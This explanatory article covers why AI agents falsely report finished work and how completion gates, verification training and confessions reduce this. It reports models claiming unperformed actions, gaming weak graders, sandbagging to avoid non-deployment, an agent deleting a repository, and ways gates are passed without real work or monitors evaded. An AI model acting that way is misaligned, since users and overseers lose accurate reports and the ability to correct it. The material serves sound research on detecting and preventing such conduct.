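Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which Claude passed on a subagent's mistaken claim. Claude was monitoring a software release and later helped investigate an incident that the release had caused. It listed an alert as part of the incident, and the user asked whether that was right. The alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change took effect, so the change couldn't have caused it. The subagent's own message, which Claude relayed, placed the alert four minutes before the change.

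Comparing the two times was enough to find this error, without a second model or a new test, but the main agent didn't compare them until the user objected. Anthropic put the case in a group of 41 sessions, out of 886 from everyday internal use, in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 41 involved subagents.

Errors become harder to find as they pass from one agent to the next, because later agents build on them. *Maat* (2026) gives the example of an invented discount that becomes an incorrect invoice. Later agents can do every step correctly and still produce a wrong result, so the final document may look consistent.

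*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured this in a chain of four stages. Each false statement began as a simple factual claim that anyone could look up and ended as part of an approved conclusion. GPT-4o's ability to detect the false statements fell by 21 percentage points along the way. Checking at the handoffs instead of at the end, with the same tools, reduced the share that survived by 42 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from checking more than once, but a claim is also easier to check early, before other text is built around it.

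The main agent therefore needs to check a subagent's claim before using it. It can do this only if the subagent also sends evidence, such as the command it ran and the output. For the refund, the main agent could check a payment record showing card 4417, but not the bare statement that "the money went back to the original card".

Agreement among several subagents is weak support for a claim if they all got it from the same source. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, honest agents continued to pass on the false evidence after the deceptive agent had left. The paper recommends recording whether an agent saw the evidence itself or heard it from another agent. A main agent could do the same in its report to the customer. If it hasn't seen the payment record, it can write that a subagent reported the refund, but not that it has confirmed the refund.

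## Making a passed check a condition of reporting success

An agent can skip a good check, or run it, see it fail and still tell the user that the work is done. A completion gate takes these decisions away from the agent. When the agent tries to finish, the harness runs a check chosen in advance. If the check passes, the run ends. If it fails, the harness gives the agent the output, and the agent continues working.

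### An instruction compared with a gate

Claude Code users can make a check mandatory with a hook, a script that the harness runs at a set point in a session. A Stop hook runs whenever Claude finishes responding. According to Anthropic's reference documentation, exit code 0 lets Claude stop, while exit code 2 keeps it working and gives it the script's error message as the reason. In one example, a script runs the project's tests when an agent marks a task as completed, and returns code 2 if they fail. A hook can also use a model to judge whether the work is complete, or start a subagent that inspects the files.

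The alternative is an instruction such as "run the full check before you finish". As Sarajčić (2026) points out in *The agent said it ran the checks*, the agent has to remember the instruction, decide that it applies, run the right command, interpret the result and report it correctly. The agent can make a mistake at any of these steps and still write a convincing final message.

An agent can also follow the instruction but run a check that misses its mistakes. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a model that responded to a reminder by confirming that its document compiled, but missed that it had made word replacements the task didn't allow. Checking can do damage too. Another agent, told to verify its work, deleted a code repository to prepare for a second test. This removed a script the task needed, and the agent failed a task it had passed without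 the instruction.

### Gates that accept the wrong evidence

A required check can let unfinished work through if its condition is too weak. SimpleAgent, the minimal harness that Hamdi and colleagues built, required only that the agent's latest run end with exit code 0. A program that prints one number and stops meets this condition. A harness should instead run a named set of tests itself and confirm that the expected number of them ran.

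Some gates pass because they find nothing to examine. A rule that a report must contain no broken links passes an empty report, so an agent could satisfy it by deleting its work. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call this defect vacuity in *Bounded Loops*. They found 47 such gates in their own catalogue of agent loops, which had already shipped and passed review. One gate meant to catch invented legal citations looked only for citations to the series of law reports on its list, so it never examined an invented case from an unlisted series. The remedy is to require that the work exists before testing it.

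Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates and then tested them on 209 deliberately damaged results. The gates accepted none of these, but they accepted 23.3% of results damaged in new ways. A gate can therefore catch every fault its designers thought of and still miss many others.

A gate is also weak if the agent supplies the value the gate checks. If the agent writes "all tests passed" in a status file and the gate reads that file, the gate only repeats the agent's claim. The gate should read the test program's output instead.

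Even a real pass applies only to the version of the code that the agent tested. SimpleAgent didn't check that the submitted version was the tested one, which is how 14 of the 15 untested last-minute edits mentioned earlier got through. In one of the 15 cases, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its formula for permanent strain after its tests had passed, and the version it submitted gave negative accumulated strain, which is impossible.

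To catch edits made after testing, the harness can compute a hash of the files when the tests run. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the files change. If the hash is different at submission, the harness runs the tests again. The hash should cover the test files too, because an agent that can edit the tests can pass the gate without fixing the code. Running the tests from a copy that the agent can't edit is safer still.

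The gate that checks the work shouldn't also edit it. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a gate that can only read. If a gate could repair a faulty patch and then record a success, nobody could tell from the record whether the agent's own work had passed. *StateAct* also restricts its gate, which receives the user's instruction and the state of the machine but not the agent's plan or its reasons for finishing, so a persuasive account from the agent can't influence the verdict.

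Some requirements need a model's judgement, and a model can be wrong or open to persuasion. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use a model as a judge that can reject work but can't approve it alone, since a result must also pass an ordinary test. Adding the judge can't let through more wrong results than the test alone would, but it can lead to more rejections of good work.

### Why retries can add false claims

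Sending work back gives the agent more chances to pass by luck. In the earlier example where 30% of candidates are correct, an agent that reports success only when the check passes makes 54 claims of success per hundred tasks, of which 27 are false. If it makes a fresh attempt after each rejection, up to three attempts in all, with the same chances each time, it makes 90 claims, of which about 45 are false.

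Half of the claims are false in both cases, but the number of false claims per task rises by two thirds. Real repairs should do better than fresh attempts because the agent has seen what went wrong, but they could do worse if the agent learns to satisfy the check without fixing the problem. Hiding some tests from the agent until its final version would help expose this.

### Gates that give up

Without a limit on retries, an agent that can't fix a problem might never stop. But if the harness ends the run at the limit without recording a failure, the result can look like a success.

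If a Stop hook in Claude Code blocks eight times in a row, the harness overrides it and ends the turn, even though the check still fails. The count restarts whenever Claude calls a tool, so the limit mainly catches an agent that keeps replying without doing anything. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, the user sees a warning when the limit ends a turn, and the agent can also stop if a model acting as the gate marks its condition as impossible to meet.

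A warning helps a person at the screen, but a program that starts agents automatically may read only their exit codes. Sarajčić reports that Codex can record a completed turn and return exit code 0 after using up its verification attempts. The harness should store the gate's last verdict separately and treat the run as successful only if that verdict is a pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues also reserve part of the run's budget so that the run still leaves a written handoff if it reaches its limit.

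A gate can also fail open, meaning that an error in the check lets the agent finish. Most Claude Code hooks work this way by default. Unless the hook returns a structured decision, an exit code other than 0 or 2 counts as an error in the hook and the action goes ahead. Test programs commonly exit with code 1 when a test fails, so a Stop hook that only ran the tests would let Claude stop after a failure.

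Anthropic's example avoids this by turning any failure of the test command into code 2. But it also returns code 2 if the test program is missing, so the agent gets the message "Tests not passing" although no test has run. The agent might then start changing correct code.

### Long-running loops

Some agents work in repeated cycles towards an open-ended goal, such as more sign-ups for a website. Each cycle ends with a decision about whether the latest change was an improvement. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested three ways of making that decision with the same agent, tools and task.

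The agent edited a sign-up page and the steps that follow it. After each cycle, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up. The simulator ran on a separate network, and the researchers confirmed before every run that the agent couldn't reach it. If the gate accepted a change, the change stayed on the site. If not, the harness restored the previous version. The three gates were:

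- a self-verdict, which accepted a change if the agent had edited files and explained why the edit should help;
- a judge, which was a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, with instructions to reject by default;
- an external measurement, which accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

Park and Choi ran a second task in which success was visible in the files. The page had to meet five stated requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The table gives the false-progress rate, which is the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement or made things worse.

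| Gate | Success hidden (sign-ups) | Success visible (stated requirements) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-verdict | 56% | 50% |
| Judge | 44% | 0% |
| External measurement | 0% | 0% |

The zeros for external measurement follow from its rule, so they aren't a finding. The judge made no false acceptances when it could compare the page with a list of requirements, but on the sign-up task it accepted 40% of the unhelpful changes and rejected 37.5% of the helpful ones. For example, it accepted a new headline section with a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23. The judge could check how long the page had become, but not how users would react to it.

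On the sign-up task, the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so its claims could not show which changes had helped. In one run under the self-verdict, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The gate also accepted the next three, which included a customer testimonial and reduced sign-ups to 91. On average, sites under the self-verdict ended the run 19% below their best level.

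Using the sign-up numbers in the gate seems to have mattered more than showing them to the agent. The final average was 113 sign-ups when the agent saw the numbers and 110 when it learned only whether the gate had accepted its change.

This was a pilot with three runs of six cycles for each gate. The judge's 44% is four of only nine accepted changes. The rates also depend on how the simulator responds to features such as page length. An external measurement can also reward the wrong thing. When the agent removed email verification, sign-ups rose, which counted as progress under the measurement, but the judge flagged that the extra sign-ups would be unverified.

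### Trials with and without a gate

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of ways to make agents check their work, testing 17 designs with seven models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Without any of these designs, the agents solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Design | Terminal-Bench, change in points | SWE-bench Verified, change in points | Cost relative to no intervention |
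|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08×, 0.94× |
| Instruction in the user's message | +1.2 | −1.1 | 1.03×, 0.93× |
| Reminders during the work (3 designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85× to 1.12× |
| Gates at the end (8 designs) | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76× |
| Separate critic (4 designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00× to 1.25× |

These gates prompted the agent to recheck its work, or rejected its attempt to finish and prompted it to continue, without running a test. The critic was a cheaper model that could run its own checks, so it could give the agent new evidence. In one task, where the agent had to extract dates from log files, the critic tried a line with the date before the IP address, which the agent's program missed. The agent then fixed the program. The results suggest that giving the agent a specific failure to fix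 is more useful than telling it to recheck its work or continue.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many tasks the agents solved, not what they claimed. If every run had ended with a claim of success, the best gate would have reduced false claims on Terminal-Bench from about 45 to 39 per hundred tasks, and the best critic to 35.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) came closer to measuring false claims directly. The tasks involved looking up and combining data, and the gate accepted a report of "complete" only with a certificate. For each part of the answer, the certificate had to state the value, the tool results behind it and the calculation that produced it. A program checked that those results existed, came from successful calls and covered the right subject and dates, and it repeated the calculation. If any check failed, the agent had to continue.

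Liu compared this gate with three other stopping rules: an existing critic component, the same component inside its original controller, and a language model that read the full record. Half of the 132 runs for each rule started with all the evidence in place, and half started with some missing that the agent could still obtain.

| Stopping rule | Unsupported "complete", of 66 runs with something missing | Supported "complete", of all 132 runs | Failed to accept finished work, of 66 runs |
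|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Certificate gate | 0 | 97 | 0 |

With the controller, all 132 runs ended in a claim of completion, and 30% of those claims lacked support. With the certificate gate, 97 runs ended in a claim, all with support, and the other 35 ended without one. With the language model, there were also fewer unsupported claims than with the controller, but partly because it rejected work that was already finished. The certificate gate added about 4,700 tokens and a quarter of a cent per run compared with the controller.

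Liu planted faults of the kinds that the gate was built to detect, which makes the zero less impressive. The gate also had no unsupported completions in 18 runs with three kinds of fault from outside the original set, compared with 6 for the controller. But the program had a trusted list of what each answer required, and in ordinary use somebody would have to write that list. A supported answer can also be false if the tool returned wrong data.

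There is very little other direct evidence. Liu's study and the pilot by Park and Choi both used simulated tasks, and neither tested a coding agent that can't finish until the project's tests pass. Researchers could do this fairly simply by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without that requirement, then comparing its closing messages with the results of hidden tests.

### Three outcomes in the final report

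A report with only "done" and "not done" has no place for work that the agent couldn't check. If the agent calls such work done, the user believes that somebody confirmed it. If it calls the work failed, the user may repeat something that succeeded. So the report needs a third outcome. For the flight refund, the three could look like this:

| Outcome | When it applies | What the agent could write |
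|---|---|---|
| Passed | A check on the final result found no error | "I refunded $240. The payment record shows that it went to card 4417." |
| Failed | A check found an error that the agent hasn't fixed | "The refund went to card 9032 instead of the card you paid with. I've passed this to our staff." |
| Could not check | No check ran, or it gave no usable answer | "I requested a $240 refund, but I couldn't open the payment record to confirm which card received it." |

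Each message names the evidence, so the customer knows what the agent looked at.

It can be hard to tell a failed result from a broken check. If a test can't read a file, the agent may have written a bad file or the test's own data may be damaged. Bhardwaj and colleagues count the work as failed if the file was part of the agent's work, and treat the outcome as unknown if the file belonged to the checker. Missing work also counts as a failure, so an agent can't get a "could not check" result by deleting what it was supposed to produce.

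The harness should let a run end with "could not check" as its recorded outcome. If the harness treats that outcome as a pass, the agent can report success without having passed the check. If it treats the outcome as a failure and sends the agent back, the agent may use up its remaining attempts trying to fix work that has nothing wrong with it.

### When to say "done"

Even after a pass, the result may be wrong, so how sure an agent should be before it says "done" depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let

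- p be the chance that the result is right;
- L be the cost of a false "done";
- w be the cost of needless doubt, when the agent hedges about a result that is in fact right.

Saying "done" costs (1 − p)L on average, because it does harm only if the result is wrong. Expressing doubt costs pw on average. "Done" is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p)L < pw, which is the same as p > L / (L + w).

If a false "done" is nine times as bad as needless doubt (L = 9, w = 1), the agent should be more than 90% sure before it reports success. If the two are equally bad, more than 50% is enough.

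The chance p depends on the check's verdict and on the agent's initial accuracy. With the same check as in the earlier examples, it comes out as follows:

| Chance that the result is right | Agent right 30% of the time | Agent right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| After a pass | 50% | 90% |
| No usable answer | 30% | 80% |
| After an error verdict | 7% | 40% |

The middle row assumes that checks break equally often on right and wrong results. With L = 9, one pass is barely enough to justify reporting "done" for the more accurate agent and far from enough for the less accurate one. The less accurate agent would need four passes from checks with independent errors to get above 90%, but an agent's checks often share the same misreading.

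Over a hundred tasks with L = 9, the more accurate agent's total loss is 180 if it always says "done", 80 if it always expresses doubt, and 78 if it says "done" only after a pass. The check hardly improves on constant doubt. With L = 5, the losses are 100, 80 and 47, so the same check is much more useful.

The agent's own estimate of p is unreliable because models tend to be overconfident. A better source is a graded sample of past runs, which shows how often results that passed this check were right. The estimate needs updating when the model or the type of task changes.

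L also varies within a single job. A typo in a confirmation email does much less harm than a refund to the wrong card, so an agent could reasonably say "done" about the email and express doubt about the refund in the same message. Below the threshold, the agent can still report what it knows, such as "The tests pass, but they don't cover refunds to a second card."

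## Training agents to check and to admit failure

A completion gate limits what an agent can do at the end of a run, but it doesn't change the model. Developers can also train the model to check its work better or to admit failure more often. Training may itself be partly why models make false reports.

### How a reward can favour false reports

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the higher-scoring ones. A common version compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

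Suppose a model tries four times to fix a bug. It succeeds once and says so, fails twice but claims success, and fails once and admits it. The table gives the rewards under three invented grading schemes, with the difference from the group's average in parentheses.

| Attempt | Grader reads only the closing message | Grader runs tests, only a fix earns anything | Grader runs tests, admission earns 0.2 |
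|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug and says so | 1 (+0.2) | 1 (+0.75) | 1 (+0.7) |
| Fails and claims a fix (two attempts) | 1 (+0.2) | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.3) |
| Fails and admits it | 0.2 (−0.6) | 0 (−0.25) | 0.2 (−0.1) |

Under the first scheme, training reinforces the false claims as strongly as the true one and discourages admitting failure. Running tests removes the reward for a false claim, but admitting failure still gets no more reward than a false claim does. Only the third scheme rewards an honest failure more than a dishonest one. Under that scheme, if all four attempts had failed, only the one that admitted it would have scored above the average.

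The problem can arise even when the grader sees more than the message. If a grader accepts 30% of false claims and gives 0.2 for an admission of failure, a false claim still earns more on average.

### How much of this has been shown

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the behaviour of the company's own models. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it hadn't. According to the card, models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. They may also learn some deception earlier, from text in their training data.

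OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its account deserves some weight, but that account isn't experimental evidence. To find out how much the grading contributed, researchers would need to train two copies of a model in the same way, except for what information the grader had access to.

A small experiment gives more direct evidence that training with a weak grader can produce false claims about finished work. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting to train a model to write sentences with a set number of words. The model learned to add labels such as "(12)" to sentences with a different number of words, and the judge became worse at detecting violations as training went on. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such claims.

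Smyth and colleagues also cite 2026 work suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, which sometimes makes them less honest.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger, theoretical claim that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only a model's text can't teach the model to be honest, because training can shape the text to look honest. It proposes giving the supervisor signals that the model can't independently control, such as the probabilities it assigned to each word. A tool log that the harness records seems to meet the same condition, so the argument is less discouraging for agents than for chatbots.

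### Practising on the model's own mistakes

The first attempts to train self-correction had the model imitate examples of good revisions. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed why this worked poorly and proposed an alternative called SCoRe. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems and then revise each answer without being told whether it was right.

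| Training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

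Training the model to imitate examples failed in two ways. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, which differed from those the model made after training. The model could also do well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then not changing it.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own current answers, in two stages. The first rewards only the revised answer and keeps the first answer close to what the untrained model would write, so the model has real mistakes to practise on. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the revision:

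bonus = α × (reward for the revision − reward for the first answer)

With α = 2, the model gets a bonus of 2 for correcting a wrong answer, a penalty of 2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and neither if correctness doesn't change. The rewards for both answers plus the bonus total 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right answers. In principle, this could train a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because first answers became more accurate.

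After training, the model fixed about 14% of its wrong answers, up from 10%. The share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 30% to about 2%. So most of the improvement in revision came from learning when to leave an answer alone.

A test on short programs suggests that models learn to correct themselves better by practising on their own mistakes, as they do in SCoRe. Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired another model's faulty programs almost as well after learning to imitate pairs of wrong and correct answers (59.8%) as after SCoRe (60.6%). But when the models revised their own programs, accuracy fell by 1.8 points with imitation and rose by 12.2 with SCoRe. Kumar and colleagues trained the models to revise each answer only once.

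Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They built examples from the model's own wrong answers, followed each wrong answer with a check that identifies it as wrong, and ended each example with a right answer. The model learned to imitate the checks and the final answer, but not the wrong answers.

Models usually check an answer by solving the problem again. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such checks correctly classified 91% of right answers but only 57% of wrong ones. Checks that examined the answer without solving the problem again correctly classified 83% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, so Ma and colleagues used these for training.

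For the second stage, they compared a reward that depends only on whether the last answer is right with one that also scores every earlier answer and every verdict. Scoring each step improved the overall accuracy of the verdicts more, while scoring only the last answer improved error detection and pass reliability consistently.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after training on about 3,100 imitation examples, and to 84.4% after reinforcement learning with the simpler reward. Learning to check does not explain all of this gain, because the same model reached 80.2% by imitating an equal number of long solutions from a larger model. The same two stages raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 48.0% to 49.6% and then to 55.0%.

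The training used only mathematics, but Qwen's score on a set of logic questions also rose, from 38% to 62%. An instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 62% too, so the gain may come from better general training rather than from checking.

### Rewarding only the verdict

Reasoning models often write text that looks like checking but has little effect on the final answer. One response is to reward models for judging answers correctly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had small models answer mathematics problems and then judge whether their own answers were right. They rewarded the models only for correct judgements, not for solving the problems. Half of the answers in each training batch were right and half were wrong, so a model that approved every answer would earn only half the available reward.

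| | Problems solved, trained to solve | Problems solved, trained to judge | Judgements right, before training | Judgements right, trained to solve | Judgements right, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and used fewer tokens. The largest used about a quarter as many. Training models to solve problems improved their judgement less reliably. It barely changed the smallest model's judgement and made the 3B model's worse.

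The largest model, though, judged almost no better after training to judge than after the other kind of training. The models in the table also judged another model's solutions, which may be easier to assess fairly than their own. And both kinds of training relied on problems with known answers, which many agent tasks don't have.

### Learning from a teacher's repairs

Luo and colleagues applied the idea of practising on one's own mistakes to agents. After finding that terminal agents missed many errors and often failed to repair those they found, they developed Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation. A smaller model, the student, learns from a stronger one, the teacher:

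1. The student works on a task until it has produced a complete candidate.
2. The teacher takes over with the same history and the same files. A temporary instruction tells it to check the candidate, repair any defect and check again.
3. The official grader tests the result, and the researchers keep only successful runs.
4. They delete the temporary instruction, because the student won't have it in ordinary use.
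5. The student learns to imitate only the teacher's part. Its own part remains as context.

The student's candidate doesn't have to be wrong. If it is right, the teacher shows how to confirm that and stop.

Luo and colleagues used GLM-5.2 as the teacher and compared this method with copying whole teacher runs on the same tasks. Each student trained on about 7,500 examples.

| | Untrained | Copying whole teacher runs | Learning from the teacher's checks and repairs |
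|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench2.1, Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| TerminalBench2.1, Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| TerminalBench2.1, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-27B | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The new method raised success on the terminal tasks by 9.74 to 16.85 points over the untrained models and by 4.49 to 8.61 points over copying whole runs. The training tasks were all terminal tasks, so SWE-bench Verified tests whether the skill transfers to a different kind of work. On that benchmark, copying whole runs lowered scores sharply, while the new method slightly lowered the smallest model's score and raised the scores of the other two.

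In a separate test with the 9B model, the teacher continued from candidates produced by different models. The success rate was 33.3% with the student's own candidates, 31.5% and 31.8% with those of two related models, and 29.2% with the teacher's. The first three rates differ little compared with the variation between runs, so the candidates may only need to resemble the student's own.

Better checking and repair explain only part of the gain. On average, the students' first candidates improved by 5.5 points, and the improvement after the first candidate grew by another 7.2 points.

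All these figures measure task success, not the honesty of reports. If every run ended with a claim of success, the training would have reduced false claims from 73 to 64 per hundred tasks for the 9B model and from 54 to 37 for the 27B model. But the researchers kept only successful runs, so the training data included no examples of a teacher model reporting that it couldn't finish. The student models might learn to repair more of their work and still report the remaining failures as successes.

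### Rewarding an admission of failure

OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model more directly on what it reports, by giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting this. Some coding tasks were far too large or needed a network connection or hardware that wasn't available. In other tasks, the browsing tool was switched off or returned errors, or the user asked about an image that wasn't attached.

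| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions where the model declined to answer | 44% | 53% |

The three large improvements are on tests that closely resemble the training. Performance on the last test, an existing benchmark called AbstentionBench, improved much less. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report results for an otherwise identical model without this training.

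OpenAI also used a monitor that reads models' reasoning to look for deception in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On an internal test set, 81% of its flags were correct, though that share would be lower in real use if deception is rarer there.

Rewarding admissions can also teach a model to give up too easily. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know" or undoing a change. An attempt with probability p of success has an average reward of p, so the fallback has the higher average reward when p is below c. If only success is rewarded, even an attempt that will probably fail has a higher average reward than stopping.

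With standard training methods, this reward was hard to use. In one maze, the model could walk to the goal or fall back to a nearby safe square. When c was 0.3 or more, it soon chose the safe square every time, and when c was 0.1, it almost never did. Once a model nearly always takes the fallback, it has hardly any successes left to learn from.

Arora and colleagues therefore trained the model to maximise a different quantity:

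(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

The cautious model admitted failure on most of the problems the original model had got wrong, which is a large gain in honesty. But the original model can have solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious one solved at most 17.8%. At least a third of the answers it gave were wrong, a much higher share than if it had answered only when it had an 80% chance of being right. Part of the reason may be the new objective, which is designed to keep some unlikely attempts going.

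### Confessions

A single reward for the whole response has to combine honesty with correctness, style and other goals. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, a second report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test can earn a reward for admitting it without losing the one it got by cheating.

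The grader has no access to the truth either, so the method depends on honesty being the easier way to earn reward. In an example from Barak and colleagues, a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so trying to fool it earns more reward on average. Suppose the confession grader would also accept a lie half the time. A confession that shows exactly how the model cheated then earns more reward on average than lying if the grader accepts it more than half the time.

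In the word-counting experiment, the same weak judge graded the confessions. The model's answers got better at fooling the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all the violations.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess in 4.4% of all responses, including those in which it followed instructions. If it had broken instructions in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of the violations.

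Most missed confessions happened because the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its mistake. An airline agent that thinks travel credit counts as a refund probably wouldn't confess to anything. Confessions also don't change the original message, so they help the user only if someone reads them or the harness acts on them.

In follow-up tests in January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training, on tasks unlike those in training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely after training to say that it had failed an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. When it hadn't misbehaved, training made little difference.

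Results seemed to get worse on one test of deliberately poor performance, in which the model was told it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures to confess, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Confessions were also often less useful to a monitor than the model's reasoning, although some of those tests measured the influence of a hint rather than wrongdoing. Barak and colleagues note that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and still leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

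### Whether the gains last in new settings

OpenAI has continued to run the GPT-5 deception tests on later models. By the time it published the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, it had expanded the tests to cover two deceptive behaviours found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Neither was among the obstacles in the original training, so new forms of deception can appear while the old ones decline.

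OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further progress. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention a missing search tool ten times as often. OpenAI credits the improvement to changes throughout training, from the choice of text to the grading, but doesn't say how much came from impossible tasks or confessions. It built several of the card's tests after training had finished, and such tests give better evidence that the behaviour carries over to new situations. But the ones it identifies test whether the model obeys restrictions rather than whether it reports honestly.

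Measuring how often models deceive users may also become harder. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning, like the one used on GPT-5, could therefore flag fewer responses even if the model deceived users just as often. The coding test is less affected because it evaluates the final message.

GPT-5.6 Sol came out about a year after OpenAI described training on impossible tasks, but in OverclaimBench it still gave misleading reports on most of the file reviews it left incomplete. Nothing prevented it from finishing those reviews, and training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it stopped early. Developers could also train for this case by having a program compare each report with the tool log and rewarding the agent for naming the files it didn't open.
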